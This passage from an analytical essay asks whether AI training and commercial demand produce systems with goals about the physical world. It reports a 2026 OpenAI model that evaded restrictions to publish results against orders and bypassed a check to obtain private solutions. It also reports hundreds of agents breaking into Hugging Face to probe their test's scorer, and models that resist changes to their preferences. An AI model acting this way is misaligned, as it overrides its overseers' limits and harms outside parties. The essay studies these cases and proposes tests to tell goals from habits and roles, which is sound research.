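√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if n is 51 and about 0.011 if n is 5,001. An agent that can carry out longer sequences must contain a more accurate model.

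The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and we ask the agent to push it ten times. It can choose the goal that the door opens at most k times or the goal that it opens more than k times, and it must commit to one with its first action. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6, because that has a probability of 0.65, and "at most k" when k is 7, because that has a probability of 0.62. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

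Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as they mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The version for partly random agents requires δ to be below one half and allows a somewhat larger error.

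The theorem doesn't apply to every capable system. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no information about the probabilities to be perfect at goals it must achieve in its next step. And the model only has to cover the environment in which the agent is competent. The sealed prover needs a model of what each tactic does to a statement, but not of how data centres work. The networked prover needs a model of servers and files, so it is more likely to detect when another machine would help.

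But even an excellent model of the physical world isn't a goal about it. In the theorem, someone else supplies the goal, and the agent would use the same knowledge of the door whether asked to open it or to keep it shut. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would do if nobody asked for anything. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. A world model makes goals about the material world easier to pursue, but any preference among the outcomes has to come from somewhere else.

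### How strongly each kind of training favours material-world goals

Training a system to predict fixed text does not directly select for goals about the world, though it supplies knowledge and human examples from which later training can build such goals. Reinforcement learning in a sealed formal environment can strongly push a system to pursue proofs or wins, but puts almost no pressure on it to pursue anything outside that environment. Such training could produce a very capable prover with no goals about the material world, as seems to have happened with AlphaProof.

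Training selects much more strongly for pursuing goals in the material world when tasks are long, the system has tools and a network, and its score depends on what happened in the world. The system then has to steer physical things, such as the contents of a company's servers, towards a particular state, and it scores higher if it persists and acquires extra resources. Unless developers reliably penalise these behaviours, training will reinforce them whenever they occur.

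Even then, the goals need not last beyond the task. If developers train a system on thousands of different jobs, a fixed desire for any one result would hurt its performance on most of the others. It does better to adopt whatever goal the instructions contain and drop it afterwards. The goals most likely to last are those for things that help with nearly every job, such as more computing power, staying in operation, approval from whoever assigns the score, or the score itself. Varied training on real tasks therefore favours temporary goals about the material world quite strongly, and lasting ones less strongly.

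A developer could avoid most of this pressure by keeping the environment sealed and the tasks short. But the resulting system would have no practice at the long jobs in the outside world that people might pay for.

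## What developers and customers select for

Whoever pays for AI systems influences how developers train them and which ones stay in use. If customers were content with a theorem prover in a sealed environment, developers would have little reason to connect it to anything else. Several writers expect customers to want systems that do much more.

### Gwern on tools and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues against relying on tool AIs, which give advice and leave people to act on it. He thinks agents will outcompete tool AIs because they are more useful and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

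The argument about usefulness starts from the fact that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver who consults Google Maps wants to be at her destination, and might prefer not to drive at all. A person who has to approve every step also slows the work down. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and a machine does the rest s times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

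1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The overall speedup is always less than 1/h, where h is the human's share of the original time. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in its decisions, so no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. Suppose a proof takes ten hours, including one hour for a mathematician to check it. If a machine does the other nine hours' work in nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes and the mathematician's check takes up 87% of that time, so the obvious next way to save time is to remove the mathematician from the process.

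People can also make the results worse. In competitions where people teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

This part of the argument seems right, but a company can sometimes remove the person without adding an agent. For example, a proof checker can replace the mathematician without planning anything. The argument is stronger for work that no program can check, such as running a business, where someone or something has to keep deciding what to do next.

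Gwern's less familiar argument is that choosing its own actions can make a system more intelligent. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range with every test, so ten tests are enough (2^10 is 1,024). A system can also choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to work on a question and which settings to use in its own training. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, first learned to predict human players' moves, and Gwern attributes its rise from professional to superhuman level to the games it later played against itself.

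Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool and sometimes beat it, because the agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

Gwern gives good reasons to expect developers to favour systems that choose what to examine and compute, but most of the choices he describes have nothing to do with the material world. AlphaZero, for example, chose every move that produced its training data, and all of those moves were in board games. Gwern's argument gives reason to expect goals about the material world only where a system learns best by acting in it, as with a robot learning to grip things.

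### Carlsmith's reasons to expect planners

Joe Carlsmith defines what people would be building more precisely in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He describes an agentic planner as a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness if its model covers things like what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

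Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that have both:

- *Usefulness.* Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, often in situations that allow little trial and error.
- *Available techniques.* A planner may be the cheapest thing to train even for tasks that don't require one. Similarly, if the only cheap wood is flammable, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones.
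- *By-products of sophistication.* Training a system hard enough on a task such as predicting text might produce internal planning that its developers didn't intend and can't detect.

He gives most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. He has some doubts that they are, because translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning, and people have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need the abilities humans use for a task.

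A company could also plan by combining systems that don't plan individually. Carlsmith imagines one system that proposes business strategies, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen strategy into tasks. None of these systems is trying to maximise earnings, but together they plan how to do so. A person could do one of the four jobs and act as a check, though Carlsmith thinks there may be pressure to replace slow people there too. If companies worked this way, the selection claim would be true only of the combined system.

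### What companies build and buy

There is good evidence that developers are building agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe 30 prominent products that can turn a broad instruction into several steps and make changes on a computer. Developers released 24 of them, or gave them major new abilities as agents, in 2024 and 2025. The Index rates autonomy from 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to 5, where the user only watches:

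| Kind of product | Number in the Index | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents during setup | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents in use | 13 | 3 to 5 |

Staufer and colleagues chose these products because they were agents, so the Index can't show what share of AI products are agents. The Index cites a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey as a sign of demand. In that survey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This is weak evidence of lasting demand, since companies can experiment with agents without going on to adopt them, and Staufer and colleagues warn that reports about the promise of agents are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

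Developers have also begun to use AI in their own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

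Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants rather than as replacements. If the estimate is roughly right, a company can gain a great deal while people stay in charge, which counts against Gwern's argument about usefulness. However, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Genewein and colleagues expect any tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

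### Competing on the length of tasks

METR is better known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system, and fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The time at which that chance falls to 50% is the system's time horizon. A system with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the system itself takes.

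*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The true horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

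According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". If so, developers are selecting partly for the length of the tasks a model can complete. Persistence helps with long tasks, so this competition should favour it. But METR chooses the tasks, and a model that abandoned a debugging job to pursue its own aim would score badly. The competition is therefore evidence of demand for systems that stick to the goals they are given.

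The measure has many critics. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that, in the companies' messy everyday work, AI can complete only much shorter tasks than the chart implies.

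METR responded to part of this in November 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models still lag on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

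These criticisms weaken forecasts based on the chart more than they weaken its relevance to selection, because a flawed measure can still affect what developers build, just as a bad exam affects what schools teach. If companies compete on tasks that a program can score, they will tend to build systems that are good at reaching clear targets, whether or not those systems can run a business.

### A user's goals and a system's own

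Customers can want agents without wanting systems that have goals of their own. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight wants it to pursue her goal and then stop. Carlsmith notes that a system can plan how to do a task someone gives it without having any other continuing objectives. Staufer and colleagues likewise use "autonomy" to mean working without a person in the loop rather than having an independent will.

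Neither the Index nor McKinsey's survey shows any demand for systems with final goals that their users didn't choose. Such a goal would usually make a product worse. For example, an AI travel agent that cared about sending people to Lisbon would be no use to a customer who wanted to ski.

People might nevertheless get systems with goals about the material world without wanting them, just as they might get flammable tables. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that engineers can't keep their AIs docile just by wishing it. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* points out that people will copy the models that *seem* more useful. Suppose a theorem prover has acquired a lasting desire for extra machines as well as for proofs. If it satisfies that desire only when machines are idle and the bill stays the same, the desire gives customers no reason to switch to another prover.

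An agent can also keep pursuing a user's goal after the user has stopped paying attention to it. If a company tells an agent to keep its website running, the agent has a goal about physical servers, and that goal may last for years. The people who gave the instruction may leave, and their successors may not know about it. While the instruction stands, it is hard to tell this agent from one that wants the website to run regardless of instructions. The two should behave differently once someone cancels the instruction.

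Market data can't show how often the demand for agents leads to systems with goals of their own. A system that pursues only its users' goals and one that also has hidden goals could sell equally well as long as the hidden goals don't conflict with the users' goals. The demand for agents that carry out instructions is well documented, but the claim that it leads to independent goals is still a conjecture about training.

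### What holds agents back

Customers often limit the autonomy of the AI agents they use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that its models took through software tools for outside customers. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. An Anthropic model made these judgements, and customers may have had safeguards that it couldn't detect.

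Anthropic found that people give its coding agent, Claude Code, more freedom as they get used to it. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Some of the new users' caution may reflect the default settings, which require approval for every action.

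Supervision may decline as agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose it costs $20 to have someone check a job, and the check would prevent a failure that otherwise happens once in a hundred jobs. The check is worth paying for if a failure costs more than $2,000. If a better agent fails only once in a thousand jobs, a failure must cost more than $20,000 to justify the check. Customers who supervise agents because they fear mistakes will then supervise them less, even if nobody has learned anything about the agents' goals.

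Liability could slow the adoption of agents by making companies pay for damage whose cost would otherwise fall on others. So far there is little direct evidence that it does. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a browser agent made by Perplexity, but the complaint was that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. They also found that makers of business agents generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, though he expects the commercial pressure to remain. Both sides are guessing about how large these effects will be.

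OpenAI also paused some of its own training in August and September 2026 after its agents got around their restrictions. The pause is direct evidence that a developer will sometimes act against systems that do more than people ask. It is weaker evidence that developers select against agents in general, since OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

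## What tests and incidents show about goals in current AI systems

When an AI agent gets around a restriction to finish a job, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, it is natural to say that the agent wanted something. But the same behaviour could have other causes. Suppose the networked prover takes a second machine without permission. There are at least three possible explanations:

- *A goal.* The prover takes the machine because it expects to find more proofs with it. It should then stop when a second machine is useless, and look for other help if someone blocks its access.
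- *A habit.* Training reinforced taking machines, so the prover does it whenever a task resembles the ones it trained on, whether or not it helps.
- *A role.* The prompt, or the human writing that the prover learned from, suggests a resourceful programmer who would take the machine, and the prover acts the part. A prompt that suggests a cautious employee should change what it does.

These explanations can overlap. A system may take on a goal for as long as it plays a role, and a habit of persistence can lead it to keep pursuing whatever goal the prompt contains.

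### How fully models use their abilities

A system with a goal should use the abilities that help it achieve that goal. This is hard to test because a system may fail for lack of skill rather than lack of trying. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a mouse that often mistakes where the cheese is gets a low score however much it wants cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for skill by comparing a model's result with the best result that its own abilities permit:

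goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and a model that made full use of its skill at measuring would reach 17. If the model reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

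To estimate how well a model could do the whole job, Everitt and colleagues first tested it on each part separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of a block. Each measurement was off by about 10% of the height, and they told the model that it could measure as often as it liked. They then simulated the whole job, assuming the model would do each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

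The tests, run in the spring of 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides building the two-block tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added. No model made full use of its abilities on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate the block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro once wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse tower than it could have.

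The role a prompt gives a model explains part of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, though, it fell well short of using its full abilities. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that each has a stable tendency that doesn't come from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Such training could have produced a habit of stopping early, or a competing goal of saving time.

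The experiment measures only how hard a model works towards a goal that someone has just given it. A model could score 1 without having any goals of its own, or score 0.5 because it has several. The experiment also covers only one toy world and leaves out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the results of their own actions.

### Whether stated preferences are consistent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models for goals that nobody had assigned. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and made it answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. They asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers.

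They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, like the agent with the three pens, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In twenty invented two-stage scenarios, they tended to value a first stage by how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities with unrealistic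 ones.

Many of the preferences concerned the material world, and some were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Most larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

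Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". This seems right if a value system is a consistent ranking, but a ranking isn't yet a goal. A good novelist could answer all their questions consistently on behalf of a character without wanting what the character wants. Larger models are better at imitating people, and people mostly agree on the easy comparisons. The rankings of different models also became more alike as the models grew, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. We should expect this convergence if the preferences come largely from human writing.

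The method may also make preferences look firmer than they are, because a model can't answer that it doesn't care and its choice has no consequences. A model that always answers "A" out of habit will seem indifferent between the options, because the researchers average its answers over both orders.

Two of their other findings partly answer these objections. A simple statistical model could predict the rankings from the network's internal activity, so the rankings don't exist only in the answers. But a network that predicts text needs to represent how good people consider an event to be, even if it has no preferences itself. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave answers that matched their highest-ranked option in just over 60% of cases. This is some evidence that the rankings affect more than the choice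 between two letters, but the test covered only answers about hypothetical choices, not actions.

### Systematic and random errors

If a capable model pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has a variance of 9. It has no bias, because its average answer is 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

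The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error was random. This wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. When the researchers split attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were about as accurate but much less consistent in their errors.

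As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

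Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Their results are good evidence against a simple picture in which every increase in ability makes a model more single-minded, but the prediction goes further than the measure allows. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model improves in both respects:

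| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 67% |

The larger model in this invented example is less coherent by the researchers' measure, although its answers vary much less from one attempt to the next.

Random results are also compatible with a steady aim. A poor archer's arrows land all over the field even though she is aiming at the target. And the tests had clear right answers, with little difference between what earned a good score and what the testers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces random error but not bias. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, so a group of agents that can compare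 results may be much more consistent than any one of them.

### A model that did mathematics and exceeded its instructions

The systems in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier and had little opportunity to do anything their testers hadn't planned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that had much more. It was built to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. During internal use it also took actions nobody had authorised, and OpenAI paused access to it.

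In one case, the model got around its restrictions to publish its results on a public site, although the user had told it to share them only within the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and evaded a check that would have blocked it.

The first case can be explained without any wish for publicity, because the task's own public instructions told participants to publish. The model had two conflicting orders and followed the wrong one. Earlier models had given up on publishing, but this one spent an hour getting past the restriction. The most natural explanation is that the aim came from the text it was given, and that training had made it unusually persistent in pursuing such aims.

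In the second case, the model also disclosed what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. This fits a system working too hard on its assigned task better than one with a secret aim.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and that training this model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Remembering its instructions better would probably have helped much less if the model had a lasting goal that conflicted with them. This is evidence for the innocent explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI added monitoring and other training at around the same time and doesn't give separate figures for each. OpenAI reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access.

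OpenAI doesn't connect either action with the work on Erdős's conjecture. The same model could apparently do original mathematics and exceed its instructions in other work, so we can't use a system's excellence at mathematics to predict how it will behave when it has a network connection and something blocks its way.

The conjecture was one of many mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. Levine imagines two ways a tool for proving inequalities might go wrong, neither of which involves doing anything outside mathematics. It might prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, or fail on cases that were rare in its training.

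If a mathematical paper doesn't mention unrequested actions, that is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a paper about a theorem explains why the theorem is true and doesn't report everything the system tried. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents exploited a faulty proof checker, so unrequested actions can happen in mathematical work too. To learn how often they happen, someone would have to examine complete records of the sessions, including the ones that failed.

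### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that the investigators call highly persistent.

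OpenAI had told the agents to solve each task in one particular way and had said that no other way would count. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test may have been impossible to solve that way. The agents that started using the board usually had impossible tasks and looked for a way to pass anyway.

The investigators had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

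| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these judgements carefully. They had also found the AI system unreliable, and it was a copy of a model that had taken part in the attack. The conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked is more secure than any particular number, because it also fits the messages they exchanged.

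The agents had already found answers that would have earned full marks, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify them, so the break-in couldn't have helped them. If they had only had a habit of submitting whatever matches the expected answer, they would have submitted those answers and stopped. They acted on what they believed would happen to their scores, and kept looking for other ways when one failed. Judged by persistence and sensitivity to consequences, this is strong evidence that many of them had the goal of passing the test.

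Whether an agent passes a test depends on the state of a computer outside it, so passing is a small goal about the material world. Yet this goal led to a large attack, much as a prover with the goal of finding one proof by any means might have reason to take over other people's machines. Access to infrastructure seems to have been mostly an instrumental goal, because the agents sought it for what they might learn about the scorer. There is less evidence that they had a goal of surviving. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ending their own runs, which a system with a strong final goal of staying in operation would avoid.

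Those volunteers also count against the idea that every agent wanted only its own high score. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. But other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and wrote about helping their peers or the "collective". A habit or a role seems at least as plausible an explanation for this as a goal. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, though the investigators didn't examine whether this explained the behaviour. An agent that found hundreds of others apparently working as a team may also have joined them because that was the obvious continuation of what it had read.

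Levine points out that the goal of attacking Hugging Face came from another AI agent, not from a human. But the agents already had a reason to care about the scorer because they were taking a test. The message board seems to have given a plan, and perhaps a sense of belonging to a group, to agents that already had a goal.

The role can't have been simple obedience, because the agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and a few limited what they did. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to contact a stranger under false pretences. These reservations rarely made much difference. In their search, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. People in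 groups have often reasoned this way, so the agent may have been playing a role learned from human writing. Its reasoning is also consistent with a goal that outweighed its reservations.

The incident does not fit well with Hägele and colleagues' prediction, because although individual agents raised false alarms and got in one another's way, the group worked towards much the same end for several days. It fits better with their warning about badly specified objectives, since the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer rather than do what the testers wanted.

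We can't infer from this how common the disposition is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. But of the 533 active there as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. So most agents that discovered the opportunity took it, though they were also the most likely to have impossible tasks.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results if researchers repeat a situation and change one thing at a time:

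| Finding | Result that would favour a goal | Result that would favour a habit | Result that would favour a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models measure blocks too few times | They measure more when a mistake costs more | They stop at about the same point whatever the stakes | They measure more when the prompt describes a careful surveyor |
| Large models rank outcomes consistently | They act on the ranking, unasked, when it is easy to do so | The ranking disappears when the questions have another format | The ranking changes when the model speaks as somebody else |
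| Errors become more random on longer tasks | Different failures keep producing the same side effect, such as more computing power | Each failure repeats a routine that worked in training | Failures follow changes in the character the model seems to be playing |
| A model publishes results against orders | It still tries to publish when no instruction mentions publishing | It publishes whenever a task resembles the projects it trained on | It stops when the conflicting instruction is gone |
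| Agents attack a company to learn about a scorer | They stop once they learn that their answers already pass | They carry on after learning this | They don't attack unless other agents seem to be doing it |

Some of these tests are easy to run. For example, anyone with access to the model could rerun the publishing task without the conflicting instruction. Testing the Hugging Face agents would require an isolated copy of the whole situation, including the other agents and the message board, because a single agent on its own might behave quite differently.

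A result in one column doesn't always exclude the others. An agent that attacks only when its peers do may still have the goal of passing the test but not know how to achieve it alone. Researchers would have to vary the peers and the scoring rule separately to find out which matters.

Training records could give more direct evidence about habits. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. If versions of a model saved before such a run left other people's systems alone but later versions didn't, training would be the likely cause. It would still be unclear whether the run had produced a habit or a goal, so investigators would also need to test the later versions in situations where the behaviour brings no benefit.

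Researchers can also look inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with attempts to read information about the goal from an agent's internal activity, before and after it reasons. The agent performed well when the researchers changed the task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent that reliably pursued its goal should ignore such cues, so this looks partly like a habit of responding to things that resemble goals. Reading a goal from the network's activity wouldn't be enough to show that the agent has that goal, since an actor also has to keep a character's aims in mind. Researchers would also have to alter the stored information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as others have done with networks trained on a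 game.

Much of what we know about the agents at Hugging Face comes from their written reasoning. That reasoning may not reveal the real cause of an action, and Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If this continues, investigators of the next incident may have much less evidence about why the agents acted as they did.
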